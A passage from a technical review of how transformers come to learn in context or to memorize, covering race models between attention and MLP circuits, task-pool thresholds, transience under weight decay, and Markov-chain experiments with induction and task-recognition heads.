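$$z_{\text{att}} = w\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{e^{\beta\,x_j^\top x}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}e^{\beta\,x_k^\top x}}\;\ell_j ,$$

where $\ell_j$ is the label of item $x_j$. In-context learning requires both $\beta$ and $w$ to be large. With L = 100, the copy of the query gets 1% of the attention at $\beta=0$, 17% at $\beta=3$ and 97% at $\beta=8$.

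Nguyen and Reddy call the reduced model phenomenological and stress that they did not derive it from the transformer. When they trained it by the same procedure, it reproduced the sharp transition in T and the sudden onset and later disappearance of in-context learning.

### The loss near the start of training

The derivation assumes $T \gg L \gg 1$ and very large $d$. Different items are then orthogonal and every item has length one, so the query's inner product is 1 with its copy and 0 with everything else. The prompt is unlikely to contain a second copy. Attention puts weight $e^\beta/(e^\beta+L-1)$ on the copy and $1/(e^\beta+L-1)$ on each other item.

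Multiply the attention logit by the correct label $\ell$, so that a positive number means evidence for the right answer:

$$a = \ell\, z_{\text{att}} = \frac{w}{e^\beta+L-1}\Big(e^\beta+\sum_{j\neq \text{copy}}\ell\,\ell_j\Big).$$

The other labels are random, so their sum has mean zero and variance L − 1. Early in training, $e^\beta$ is much smaller than L, and to leading order the mean of $a$ is $we^\beta/L$ and the mean of $a^2$ is $w^2/L$.

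Let $\phi$ be the MLP's logit multiplied by the correct label. The loss on one prompt is $\log(1+e^{-\phi-a})$. Since $a$ is small, expand to second order:

$$\log(1+e^{-\phi-a})\approx \log(1+e^{-\phi})-\sigma(-\phi)\,a+\tfrac12\,\sigma(\phi)\sigma(-\phi)\,a^2 .$$

Averaging over prompts gives

$$\mathcal L\approx\big\langle\log(1+e^{-\phi})\big\rangle-\frac{c_1}{L}\Big(e^\beta w-\frac{c_2w^2}{2}\Big),\qquad c_1=\langle\sigma(-\phi)\rangle,\quad c_2=\frac{\langle\sigma(\phi)\sigma(-\phi)\rangle}{c_1}.$$

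Nguyen and Reddy obtain the same expression by averaging over the number of positive labels in a prompt. The average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label, $c_1$, starts at 1/2 and falls to zero as the MLP memorizes the pool, while $c_2$ rises from 1/2 to 1.

The first term is the loss of the MLP on its own. The second is smaller by a factor of L, so at first the MLP learns almost as if the attention layer did not exist. The MLP strongly influences the attention layer, however, because $c_1$ multiplies everything the attention layer can gain.

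### How long in-context learning takes

Gradient descent on this loss with small steps gives two equations:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{L}\big(e^\beta-c_2w\big),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{L}\,w\,e^\beta .$$

Time $t$ is proportional to the number of training steps. Both parameters start near zero and initially change at a rate of order 1/L. The readout weight $w$ always moves towards a positive value, because even uniform attention puts weight 1/L on the correct label. Once $w$ is positive, $\beta$ grows, which speeds up the growth of both.

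To find the time, start from $w=0$ and $\beta=\beta_0$, and drop the term $c_2w$, which is small at first. Dividing the first equation by the second leaves $dw/d\beta=1/w$, so $w=\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}$. Substituting this into the second equation and separating the variables gives

$$\int_{\beta_0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\beta}}{\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}}\,d\beta=\frac1L\int_0^{t}c_1(t')\,dt' .$$

The upper limit can be infinity because the integrand shrinks so fast that large values of $\beta$ add almost nothing. The left side equals $\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\beta_0}$. Multiplying by 2L gives the condition for in-context learning to appear at time $t$:

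$$\sqrt{2\pi}\,L\,e^{-\beta_0}=I_T(t),\qquad I_T(t)=2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt' .$$

One can read $I_T$ as a clock for the attention layer. It runs at normal speed while the MLP knows nothing ($c_1=1/2$) and slows down as the MLP memorizes. If the pool is unlimited, the MLP can never memorize it and the clock shows ordinary training time, so in-context learning appears at

$$t_{\text{ICL}}=\sqrt{2\pi}\,L\,e^{-\beta_0}.$$

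This time is proportional to the prompt length $L$ and falls exponentially as the initial attention strength $\beta_0$ increases. With $L = 100$, it is about 250 units for $\beta_0=0$, 150 for $\beta_0=0.5$ and 410 for $\beta_0=-0.5$. If $\beta_0$ is far below zero, the time is instead approximately proportional to $Le^{-2\beta_0}$.

The solution also shows why learning looks sudden. For $\beta_0=0$, half of the waiting time passes before $\beta$ reaches 0.23, and 84% passes before $\beta$ reaches 1, when the copy still gets less than 3% of the attention. Almost all of the visible improvement happens in the last sixth of the time.

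### The condition for generalizing

The clock stops if the MLP memorizes the whole pool, because $c_1$ is then zero. Let $I_T(\infty)$ be the reading at which it stops, which Nguyen and Reddy interpret as the time the MLP takes to memorize T pairs. In-context learning appears only if

$$t_{\text{ICL}}<I_T(\infty).$$

Suppose, for example, that the MLP's error falls exponentially, $c_1=\tfrac12e^{-t/\tau}$. The clock then levels off at τ, and solving for when it reaches $t_{\text{ICL}}$ gives the following delays.

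| Memorization time τ, in units of $t_{\text{ICL}}$ | Onset of in-context learning, in units of $t_{\text{ICL}}$ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.01 | 4.7 |
| 1 or less | never |

A delay of more than three times $t_{\text{ICL}}$ occurs only when τ is within about 6% of its critical value, so most runs should learn fairly early or not at all.

Nguyen and Reddy knew of no theory that predicts how $I_T(\infty)$ grows with T, so they measured it. They trained MLPs alone on pools of 500 to 50,000 pairs, tracked $c_1$ and integrated it over time. The result was a power law,

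$$I_T(\infty)\propto T^{\,0.7}.$$

At T\*, the two times are equal, so $T_*^{0.7}\propto L\,e^{-\beta_0}$, and therefore

$$T_*\propto L^{1/0.7}\,e^{-\beta_0/0.7}\approx L^{1.43}\,e^{-1.43\,\beta_0}.$$

Doubling the prompt from 100 to 200 examples doubles the time in-context learning takes. The pool must then grow by a factor of $2^{1.43}\approx2.7$ to slow memorization by the same amount, which moves T\* from about 10,000 to about 27,000. A prompt of 50 examples would lower T\* to about 3,700.

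T\* depends on $\beta_0$, so it differs from one random initialization to the next. Shifting $\beta_0$ by 0.1 in either direction changes T\* by about 15%, so if T\* averages 10,000, a pool of 10,000 tasks may lead to either memorization or generalization.

### Limited by capacity or by speed

The condition for generalizing also covers networks that are too small to memorize the pool. In these networks, $c_1$ never reaches zero, so the clock never stops and in-context learning always appears, however slowly. Nguyen and Reddy call this the capacity-constrained case. Its threshold is the smallest T at which the MLP cannot store every pair.

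The speed-limited case, called differential learning kinetics, applies when the MLP has enough capacity to memorize the whole task pool. Memorization then finishes in a finite time, and T\* is the pool size at which it takes as long as in-context learning. Above T\*, the MLP could still memorize every task, but the attention layer learns to solve them in context first.

Their own network was limited by speed. MLPs trained alone memorized pools of up to 10,000 pairs almost perfectly, and the integral of $c_1$ stayed finite for pools of up to 50,000, five times T\*. The number of examples in a prompt, L, provides another check, because an MLP's storage capacity does not depend on it. A threshold set by capacity should therefore not change with L, while one set by speed should follow the power law above.

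In the speed-limited case, longer training does not help a network below T\* generalize, because once the MLP has memorized the pool, $c_1$ is close to zero and the attention layer receives almost no gradient. This could explain why Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold after quadrupling the length of training, although they used a different network and task and did not test for a race.

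The distribution of the data can also give in-context learning more time to emerge. Suppose item frequencies follow Zipf's law, meaning that an item's probability falls as a power of its rank. If the exponent is at most one, rare items make up most of the loss and the MLP does not finish memorizing them, so in-context learning always emerges eventually. This agrees with earlier experiments in which skewed data favoured in-context learning.

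### Why in-context learning can fade

After in-context learning has appeared, $\beta$ is large and nearly all attention goes to the copy. The attention layer then adds $w$ to the logit of the correct label, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal L\approx\big\langle\log(1+e^{-(\phi+w)})\big\rangle\approx c_3\,e^{-w},\qquad c_3=\langle e^{-\phi}\rangle .$$

The factor $e^{-w}$ also multiplies the gradient that reaches the MLP, so at $w=5$ memorization is about 150 times slower than it would be without the attention layer. Memorization still continues, and $c_3$, which starts near 1, keeps falling.

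Without weight decay, $w$ would go on growing and in-context learning would last. With weight decay of strength λ on $w$, the loss gains a term $\lambda w^2/2$ and $w$ follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=c_3e^{-w}-\lambda w .$$

Memorization is slow, so $w$ stays close to the value at which the two terms balance, $we^w=c_3/\lambda$. The Lambert W function is defined as the solution of this kind of equation, which gives

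$$w=W(c_3/\lambda).$$

As the MLP memorizes more, $c_3$ falls and $w$ falls with it. Nguyen and Reddy used λ = 0.001 on $\beta$ and $w$ to speed up the effect in the reduced model. For that value, the formula gives these numbers.

| $c_3$ | Readout weight $w$ | Probability of the correct label from attention alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
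| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

In-context learning fades when $c_3$ is about as small as λ. The last column is optimistic because an MLP that has memorized the pool also gives confident, essentially random answers on new items, and the attention layer has to outweigh those answers.

This change barely hurts performance on the seen pairs, because the MLP now provides the logits that the attention layer used to provide. Shrinking $w$ also reduces the weight decay penalty. For this to happen, the MLP must be able to memorize the pool well, and weight decay must be stronger on the attention readout than on the MLP. Most of the experiments used a weight decay of only $10^{-10}$. The MLPs that Nguyen and Reddy trained separately brought $c_3$ below $10^{-5}$, which is still far above $10^{-10}$.

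In the full transformer, stronger weight decay on the attention layer made accuracy on new items fall sooner after it had reached 99%. When the decay was too strong, the network never reached 99%, and when it was too weak, accuracy did not fall before the run ended.

The formula for $w$ does not carry over directly to larger transformers, because their attention output passes through MLPs. Stronger weight decay on an MLP can therefore slow generalization as well as memorization. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that this may explain some puzzling earlier results on regularization and transience.

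### Six tests on the full transformer

Nguyen and Reddy tested the reduced model's predictions on the original transformer, which does not separate the attention layer from the MLP. They first checked how T\* depends on the prompt length L. At each L, they trained the transformer on pools of different sizes, fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to the accuracy on new items, and took T\* from the fit. T\* grew as L to the power 1.41, and the predicted exponent was 1.43. This is their best evidence, because the predicted exponent comes entirely from MLPs trained without an attention layer, so they could not have adjusted it to fit the transformer.

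When the network cannot memorize, the time to acquire in-context learning should be proportional to the prompt length L. To test this, a new pool was drawn at every training step, which prevented memorization, and the time was recorded when accuracy on new items passed 95%. The median time over about 100 runs per prompt length grew linearly with L. It also grew linearly in a two-layer transformer.

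Those runs also tested the exponential dependence on $\beta_0$. If the initial attention strength is normally distributed across runs, the time to learn should have a long tail of very slow runs, and the measured distributions had one at every prompt length. This is weaker evidence than the exponent, since many kinds of learning that start on a nearly flat part of the loss would produce a long tail.

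Near the threshold, runs should either acquire in-context learning early or not at all. About 250 runs with different random seeds at T close to T\* showed this split. At T = 9,666, for instance, the runs that acquired in-context learning mostly did so early, and the others had not by the end of training, at about 450,000 steps.

The fifth test concerns the losses on the two kinds of test prompt after in-context learning has appeared. On new items, the loss is about $e^{-w}$. On seen items without a copy in the prompt, the attention layer picks the most similar item, whose label is wrong half of the time. A wrong label costs about $w$ and a right one almost nothing, so the average loss is about $w/2$. Eliminating $w$ gives

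$$\mathcal L_{\text{in-weights}}\approx-\tfrac12\log\mathcal L_{\text{in-context}} .$$

When the loss on new items is 0.01, the loss on seen items that have no copy should therefore be about 2.3. After in-context learning has faded, a similar argument gives the same relation with the two losses swapped. In runs with transience, the measured losses closely followed both curves. Of the six tests, this one most directly checks the independence assumption, because the formula depends on the two logits adding and on the MLP's logit being negligible at first.

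The last test changed the prompts so that each contained exactly 50 positive and 50 negative labels. The other 99 labels then always sum to minus the correct one. Repeating the derivation, the gain from the attention layer becomes

$$\frac{c_1}{L}\,w\,(e^\beta-1)$$

instead of $\frac{c_1}{L}(e^\beta w-c_2w^2/2)$. At $w=0$ and $\beta=0$ there is no longer any push towards positive $w$. A run that starts with a slightly positive $\beta$ moves towards in-context learning, and one that starts with a slightly negative $\beta$ can move to negative values of both parameters. It then attends to everything except the copy and reverses the sign of the average label, which gives a correct but very weak answer.

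The formula thus predicts that many runs will fail, and many did. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 networks for each T and counted those that ended with accuracy above 75% on new items. Far fewer succeeded than with ordinary prompts, T\* was much higher, and some runs got stuck at intermediate accuracy. Without the theory, this would be surprising, because balancing the labels doesn't change the task, and a network that looks up the copy would still get every prompt right.

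### Where the exponent of 0.7 comes from

The weakest part of the formula for T\* is the memorization law, because the exponent of 0.7 was measured on one type of MLP with one training procedure. Each step presents 128 queries regardless of pool size, so if the number of steps grows as $T^{0.7}$, the number of presentations each item needs falls as $T^{-0.3}$. A pool ten times larger then needs only half as many repetitions per item, which is odd for random labels, since learning one item's label doesn't help with another's.

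Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found the same effect in convolutional networks trained on up to 50,000 images with random labels. The number of presentations per image needed for 95% training accuracy fell with the number of images $n$ and fitted $a+b/n$. For random labels, $a$ was about 35 and $b$ about 75,000, which gives about 59 presentations with 3,125 images and 36 with 50,000. The effect also appeared when they replaced the images with random pixels, so it does not depend on similarities between natural images. It weakened when they raised the batch size and learning rate along with $n$, and for random pixels it disappeared in the larger datasets. They did not identify a mechanism.

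In their formula, the total number of training steps is proportional to $an+b$ rather than to a power of $n$. It grows on average roughly as $n^{0.8}$ over their range of $n$ and becomes nearly proportional to $n$ when $n$ is large. If the MLP of Nguyen and Reddy behaved in the same way, T\* would eventually grow only in proportion to L.

For other networks, the exponent is close to one. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports fits for generative transformers, both diffusion and GPT-style models, in which the time at which memorization sets in grows as the size of the training set to the power of 1.0 to 1.1. With an exponent of 1.1, doubling L would multiply T\* by less than two. Comparing $t_{\text{ICL}}$ with the memorization time would work equally well with any of these exponents, but the value 1.43 is specific to the network on which Nguyen and Reddy measured it.

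The linear growth of $t_{\text{ICL}}$ with L also depends on the setup. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analyzed a two-layer network without an MLP, with items and labels in separate tokens. The first layer must link each label to the item before it, and the second must then find the label whose item matches the query. They reduced the training dynamics to three parameters that start at zero, and proved that the time to learn grows as the square of the context length. If the memorization exponent were still 0.7, doubling L would multiply T\* by about seven. The number of layers cannot fully explain the difference, since Nguyen and Reddy found linear growth in a two-layer transformer too.

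Nguyen and Reddy's derivation also requires items to be nearly orthogonal, which fails if L becomes large while d stays fixed. They leave open how large L can be for a given d.

### Are the circuits independent?

The six tests support the independence assumption indirectly, above all through the relation between the two losses, but the assumption is less plausible for deeper networks. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs to classify images of handwritten characters. In-context learning appeared and later gave way to a strategy that relies on labels stored in the weights but still needs the correct label to be somewhere in the prompt. Both strategies used the same second-layer attention heads, and the switch came from changes in the first layer. In this network,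 in-context learning could not emerge quickly without the slow development of the competing strategy, whereas two separate circuits that interact only by reducing the error left for the other to learn from would be expected to slow each other down.

The two circuits can still race without being completely separate. Gibson and colleagues could move the first threshold of their Markov-chain transformers by slowing the generalizing circuit or speeding up memorization, as we would expect if the circuits were racing.

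The larger limitation is that in-context learning solves every training prompt in this task. Once it has appeared, there is very little loss left for the MLP to reduce, and the factor $e^{-w}$ makes memorization extremely slow. In linear regression, ridge leaves some loss for memorizing to remove, and no comparable factor suppresses the gradient towards memorization. The model of Nguyen and Reddy explains how the generalizing solution can arrive first in a network with room to memorize, but not why the network would keep that solution on tasks where memorizing predicts better.

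## Two thresholds in transformers trained on Markov chains

In the Markov-chain task of Gibson and colleagues, memorizing always predicts the training data better than the general solution does. The same is true in linear regression, but not in the classification task. Their two-layer transformers learn the full general solution, at least for a while, if the pool has more than about 94 chains. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above about 7,000 chains the networks never switch from it to memorization.

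A Markov chain generates a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. With ten possible tokens, a chain is defined by a 10 × 10 table of transition probabilities. Each row gives the probabilities of what follows one particular token, and is drawn uniformly at random from all probability distributions over ten tokens. As in the regression experiments, the pool of T tables stays fixed during training, and newly drawn chains test generalization. Each sequence has L = 256 tokens, and the network predicts each next token from the ones before it.

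### Four ways to predict the next token

Suppose the network has seen $k$ tokens, $s_1,\dots,s_k$, and the current one is $a$. It can use single-token statistics, which are the frequencies of the ten possible tokens so far, and transition statistics, which count how often each token has followed each other token. It can generalize or memorize with either kind.

To generalize from single-token statistics, count how often $b$ has occurred. To generalize from transitions, count only what happened after earlier copies of $a$:

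$$\hat p_{\text{single}}(b)=\frac{m_b+1}{k+10},\qquad \hat p_{\text{trans}}(b)=\frac{m_{ab}+1}{\sum_{b'}m_{ab'}+10}.$$

Here $m_b$ is the number of occurrences of $b$, and $m_{ab}$ is the number of steps from $a$ to $b$. The added 1 and 10 come from the prior over chains and matter only in short prompts. The transition formula is the counterpart of ridge in regression.

To memorize, average the predictions of the T stored tables, weighted by their fit to the prompt as in regression:

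$$\hat p_{\text{mem}}(b)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{v_t}{\sum_s v_s}\,P_t(b\mid a).$$

$P_t(b\mid a)$ is the stored probability of moving from $a$ to $b$ in chain $t$. The single-token memorizer sets $v_t=\prod_i p_t(s_i)$, where $p_t(s)$ is the long-run frequency of token $s$ in chain $t$. The transition memorizer sets $v_t$ to the probability that chain $t$ generates the whole sequence, $v_t=p_t(s_1)\prod_{i\ge2}P_t(s_i\mid s_{i-1})$. Both memorizers recall complete transition tables and differ only in how they infer which chain generated the sequence.

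An example with two tokens, A and B, shows how much the four can differ. The pool contains one chain that repeats the current token with probability 0.9 and one that switches with probability 0.9. The prompt is A B A B A B A. The 10 in the formulas becomes 2 because there are only two tokens.

| Predictor | Calculation | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing, single-token | (3 + 1)/(7 + 2) | 0.44 |
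| Generalizing, transitions | (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) | 0.80 |
| Memorizing, single-token | average of 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Memorizing, transitions | the switching chain is $9^6$ times likelier | 0.90 |

The single-token memorizer fails because both chains spend half their time on each token. Random ten-token chains differ in their long-run frequencies, so the single-token memorizer works on them. With 128 chains, however, it needs sequences of about 1,000 tokens to approach its best performance, while the transition memorizer needs about 100. The transition generalizer needs about 10,000 tokens to perform comparably to the transition memorizer.

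### Deciding which predictor a network follows

Gibson and colleagues trained networks on pools of 8 to 1,024 chains for a million steps and saved copies during training. For each copy, they compared the network's predictions with those of each predictor using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They averaged it over sequences from seen and new chains, because two predictors can agree on one kind of sequence but not the other. Nearly every copy closely matched one of the four predictors. On a plot of T against training time, the copies that matched the same predictor formed connected regions, which Gibson and colleagues call algorithmic phases. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the same four phases.

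Attention patterns also distinguished the phases. In both transition phases, the first layer attends mainly to the previous token. The second layer concentrates on tokens that immediately followed earlier copies of the current token, but only in the transition-generalizing phase.

All networks begin by generalizing from single-token statistics. With a small pool, a network then becomes a single-token memorizer and later a transition memorizer. With a larger pool, it jumps to generalizing from transitions and may become a transition memorizer much later. The same phases appeared under many changes to the network and the data, except in a one-layer transformer, which never used transitions.

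### The circuits behind the four phases

To find the connections that matter in each phase, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average over a batch and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the important connections and then checked that these were enough to reproduce the network's behavior.

In the single-token phases, the first attention layer averages over all tokens in the prompt. When the model generalizes, the first MLP converts this average directly into a prediction. When it memorizes, both MLPs combine the average with the current token and recall the probabilities of the matching chain.

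The transition generalizer is a *statistical induction head*, a circuit of two attention layers. The first layer adds a record of the previous token to each position. The second layer finds the positions whose recorded token matches the current one and averages the tokens at those positions, giving the observed frequencies of the tokens that followed the current one.

The transition memorizer uses a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a *task recognition head*. The first layer again collects pairs of neighboring tokens. The first MLP turns each pair into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$, the second attention layer averages these vectors over the prompt, and the second MLP uses the average to look up the prediction:

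$$\varphi=\frac1k\sum_{i}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat p=\psi(a,\varphi).$$

The average $\varphi$ is the *task vector*, a compact summary of which chain produced the prompt. $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear because if it were a sum of one vector for the previous token and one for the current token, the average would depend only on single-token frequencies, and it would be almost the same for A B A B A B A B as for A A A A B B B B.

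Gibson and colleagues checked that the network uses the task vector to recognize the chain. When they inserted one chain's task vector while the network processed a sequence from another chain, it predicted the next token using the transition table of the chain that the vector came from. The information in task vectors about the chain's identity also rose during training towards $\log_2 T$ bits, which is enough to identify the chain exactly. Linear decoders indicated that the vector encodes which chain is likely rather than the transition counts, at least when T is small relative to the network's width.

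For larger pools of 64 and 128 chains, the traced connections in this circuit no longer reproduced the network's predictions well on their own, and many more had to be added. Inserting another chain's task vector still changed the predictions as expected.

### From single-token to transition statistics

In this account, only the jump to the induction head is derived. Gibson and colleagues assumed an unlimited pool of chains and dropped the MLPs. Because all ten tokens are statistically interchangeable, they could then reduce the two attention layers to a few numbers. Two of these, δ and β, dominate the dynamics. δ sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, and β sets how strongly the second layer attends to positions where the first layer found copies of the current token.

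When both are zero, attention is uniform and the network predicts from single-token frequencies. When both are large, the network is an induction head. Near zero, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal L\approx \mathcal L_{\text{single}}-\frac{I\,H_L}{3L}\,\beta-\frac{F}{3L}\,\delta,\qquad H_L=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1L\approx\log L .$$

The factor 1/3 appears because three paths through the network contribute equally at this stage. I and F are positive constants that depend on the distribution of chains. For ten tokens, F is 9/110, or about 0.08.

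A cruder calculation that replaces sums over the prompt with their expected values leaves only a term proportional to βδ. Making β and δ both negative would then reduce the loss as much as making both positive, so training could go the wrong way, as it did in Nguyen and Reddy's balanced-label experiment. The linear terms prevent this by pushing both numbers upwards. These terms come from small correlations in the data. In a random ten-token chain, the probability of being back at the same token two steps later averages 10.8%, not 10%, because some tokens tend to repeat. The previous token is therefore slightly useful for predicting the next one, even to a network that does not yet track transitions.

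If the network predicts only the last token of each sequence, β grows at a steady rate proportional to $\log L/L$ until it is about one, and the loss then drops sharply. The time to the drop is therefore proportional to $L/\log L$. If the network predicts every token, short prefixes increase β faster than long ones, and the time is proportional to $L/(\log L)^2$. Lengthening sequences from 256 to 1,024 tokens should delay the drop by a factor of 3.2 with last-token prediction and 2.6 with every-token prediction.

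Gibson and colleagues tested the role of the correlations by replacing the second-to-last token of each sequence with a random one, which removes the direct push on δ. As predicted, β still grew linearly with time in the reduced model, while δ grew only quadratically. The $L/\log L$ law held in both the reduced model and a less restricted two-layer transformer trained with plain gradient descent.

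The predicted scaling failed under the conditions of the main experiments. The optimizer used there, AdamW, divides each gradient by its typical size and so cancels much of the dependence on L. With AdamW and a prediction at every token, the time to the jump was roughly constant. The scaling also failed with rotary position encoding, which the main network uses. The derivation explains why a network finds the induction head reliably and suddenly, but not when this happens in the network whose thresholds Gibson and colleagues measured.

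### The threshold near 94 chains

The induction head forms at about the same time whatever the size of the pool, whereas memorizing takes longer when there are more chains. Gibson and colleagues therefore explain the lower threshold, $T_1^*$, as a race between the induction head and the single-token memorizer. To illustrate it, they treat the network's output as a mixture of the two predictions:

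$$\hat p=\theta\,\hat p_{\text{trans}}+(1-\theta)\,\hat p_{\text{mem}} .$$

Training raises θ whenever the induction head gives the correct token a higher probability than the memorizer does. The induction head's gradient is multiplied by θ and the memorizer's by 1 − θ. At θ = 0.9, the memorizer's factor is nine times smaller, so an early lead reinforces itself even if the slower circuit would eventually predict better. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a simplified model in which a gate chooses between an in-weight and an in-context predictor.

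Gibson and colleagues searched for the smallest pool of chains at which an induction head formed within 10,000 training steps, and found a threshold of about 94 chains. The change was sharp. Among 64 networks trained on 94 chains with different random seeds, some formed an induction head early, and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Runs of Nguyen and Reddy's transformer near its threshold split similarly.

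Two interventions test the race more directly.

- *Slowing generalization.* They cut the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous token to a tenth, without changing what the network computes. This roughly doubled the threshold.
- *Speeding up memorization.* They gave the second MLP a learned vector that identified the true chain, so the network no longer had to work it out from the prompt. The threshold rose about tenfold.

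Control runs showed that each change mainly affected its intended circuit. The gradient experiment provides cleaner evidence, although its shift is smaller. As T grows, the single-token memorizer distinguishes the chains less accurately, and its loss on seen chains eventually exceeds that of the transition generalizer. This crossover cannot explain the threshold's shift in the gradient experiment, because changing a gradient does not change either predictor's loss. Supplying the chain's identity speeds up memorization but also improves the best prediction a memorizer can make, so it does not separate the effect of faster memorization from that of better prediction.

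The race explains the direction of both shifts, but not their size or the number 94. Gibson and colleagues have no formula like Nguyen and Reddy's, which combines a derived learning time with a measured memorization law.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar transition in a six-layer transformer trained on chains whose next token depends on the last several tokens. The transition appeared at every order tested, up to ten previous tokens, and it moved to smaller pools as the order increased.

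### The threshold near 7,000 chains

For moderate pools above $T_1^*$, the network first forms an induction head and eventually becomes a transition memorizer. Turnbull and Simon saw the same order in regression, where their transformers first approached the generalizing solution and later began to memorize.

Gibson and colleagues measured the time Δτ between the appearance of the induction head and the point where the training loss fell below that of the transition generalizer, which is impossible without memorizing. They fitted it with

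$$\Delta\tau\propto\frac{1}{(T_2^*-T)^{\gamma}},\qquad T_2^*\approx 7000,\quad \gamma\approx 2 .$$

A pool of 3,500 chains is 3,500 below the threshold, and a pool of 6,300 is 700 below it. The second distance is five times smaller, so memorizing the larger pool takes 5² = 25 times as long, although it has less than twice as many chains.

| T | Distance to 7,000 | Time to memorization, relative to T = 3,500 |
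|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 0.34 |
| 3,500 | 3,500 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 3.1 |
| 6,300 | 700 | 25 |
| 6,900 | 100 | 1,225 |

Both the exponent and the threshold are fitted, not derived from a theory in which the time must diverge. Predictions near the threshold are also sensitive to its value. With the same exponent, Δτ would grow 225-fold between 3,500 and 6,300 chains if the threshold were 6,500, but only 7-fold if it were 8,000. Δτ can be measured only in runs that memorize, so the divergence is always an extrapolation.

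Gibson and colleagues also measured memorization of individual chains. They counted a seen chain as memorized if the network's loss on it was more than 0.001 lower than the transition generalizer's, because networks trained on an unlimited supply of chains showed random differences of about that size. The share of memorized chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training, and they recorded the level at which the fitted curve flattened out. Networks trained on roughly 256 or more chains memorized only part of the pool. If the decline in the memorized share is extended in a straight line, it reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

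They consider this consistent with 7,000, and the two estimates are of the same order of magnitude. But they imply different outcomes for pool sizes between them. If the lower estimate is right, a network trained on 6,300 chains never memorizes, and the 25-fold delay in the example is infinite.

### What limits the number of chains a network can store

Gibson and colleagues attribute $T_2^*$ to the limited capacity of the task recognition head. To study this head in isolation, they built a minimal model in which the first MLP receives each pair of neighboring tokens directly, a plain average replaces the second attention layer, and the second MLP predicts from the current token and the average. This model cannot form an induction head, and its task vector can have any dimension D. They searched for the T at which the model's training loss was no longer lower than the transition generalizer's.

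Adding a layer to the first MLP, which encodes the pairs, barely changed this limit. Adding a hidden layer to the second MLP, which recalls the tables, raised it from about 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000. The limit also grew roughly exponentially with D until D reached 100, the number of entries in a transition table. Storing the tables and retrieving the right one therefore limits the model more than encoding the prompt does.

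The minimal model does not predict 7,000. The second MLP of the full transformer has one hidden layer, and the minimal model with that depth reaches its limit at around 100 chains. The full network presumably uses some of the extra connections that appeared in the tracing experiments at 64 and 128 chains. The minimal model's limits also come from runs of 400,000 steps, so slow learning could partly explain them.

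A task recognition head can generalize instead of memorizing. When D is at least about 100, the task vector can hold the prompt's entire transition table. If the minimal model is then trained on a very large pool, it comes close to the transition generalizer on both seen and new chains, without an induction head. The full transformer behaved similarly when its second attention layer could only average, and it showed all four phases once its width exceeded about 100. A narrow task vector forces the network to keep only what distinguishes the stored chains, and this compression ties the circuit to the training pool.

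A larger network can also favor generalization. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, found that a transformer must exceed a certain size and a certain amount of training data before it estimates transition probabilities from the prompt instead of memorizing. A smaller network has less room to memorize, but it may also lack the capacity to build the generalizing circuit. The one-layer transformer of Gibson and colleagues lacked that capacity.

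If $T_2^*$ is finite, the claim that memorization always replaces generalization eventually is false for a fixed network and a large enough pool. The memorizing predictor still has the lowest training loss, but the network cannot represent it well enough to achieve a lower loss than the general solution, however long it trains. The claim could still hold for a fixed pool and a sufficiently large network, since the minimal model's limit rises with the width of the task vector and the depth of the second MLP. Below the threshold, the network does eventually memorize, but by the fitted law this would take over a thousand times as long with 6,900 chains as with 3,500. A run stopped before then would look the same as one in which generalization was permanent.

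## Generalization as an early stage of memorization in kernel models

The race models assign generalizing and memorizing to different parts of a network and compare how fast those parts learn. Turnbull and Simon found the same sequence, generalization and then memorization, in kernel regression, a much simpler method that has no circuits and uses a fixed representation of each prompt. In their account, training on a finite pool always moves the model towards the memorizing predictor. The model learns the simple parts of that predictor first, and those parts alone come close to ridge regression.

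### Kernel regression and its order of learning

Turnbull and Simon used the linear regression task with L examples and one final input $x$, whose target the model has to predict. They wrote each prompt as a single vector,

$$z=(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_L,y_L,x),$$

which has $(d+1)L+d$ coordinates, or 47 for d = 5 and L = 7. A kernel $K(z,z')$ is a fixed measure of similarity between two such vectors. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/2h^2)$, where $h$ is its width. Given $n$ training prompts with targets $y$, kernel regression predicts

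$$\hat f(z)=\sum_{m=1}^{n}a_m K(z,z_m),\qquad a=(\mathbf K+\delta I)^{-1}y,$$

where $\mathbf K$ contains the similarities among the training prompts and $\delta$ is a small penalty. The prediction is a weighted sum over the training prompts, in which similar prompts count most. Theorists often study this method in place of neural networks because very wide networks, with suitable initial weights, train in nearly the same way. Transformers of ordinary size can also learn new features (ways of representing the input), which kernel regression cannot.

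The function that kernel regression learns depends on the kernel's eigenfunctions. An eigenfunction $\phi$ keeps its shape when one averages it against the kernel over the training distribution:

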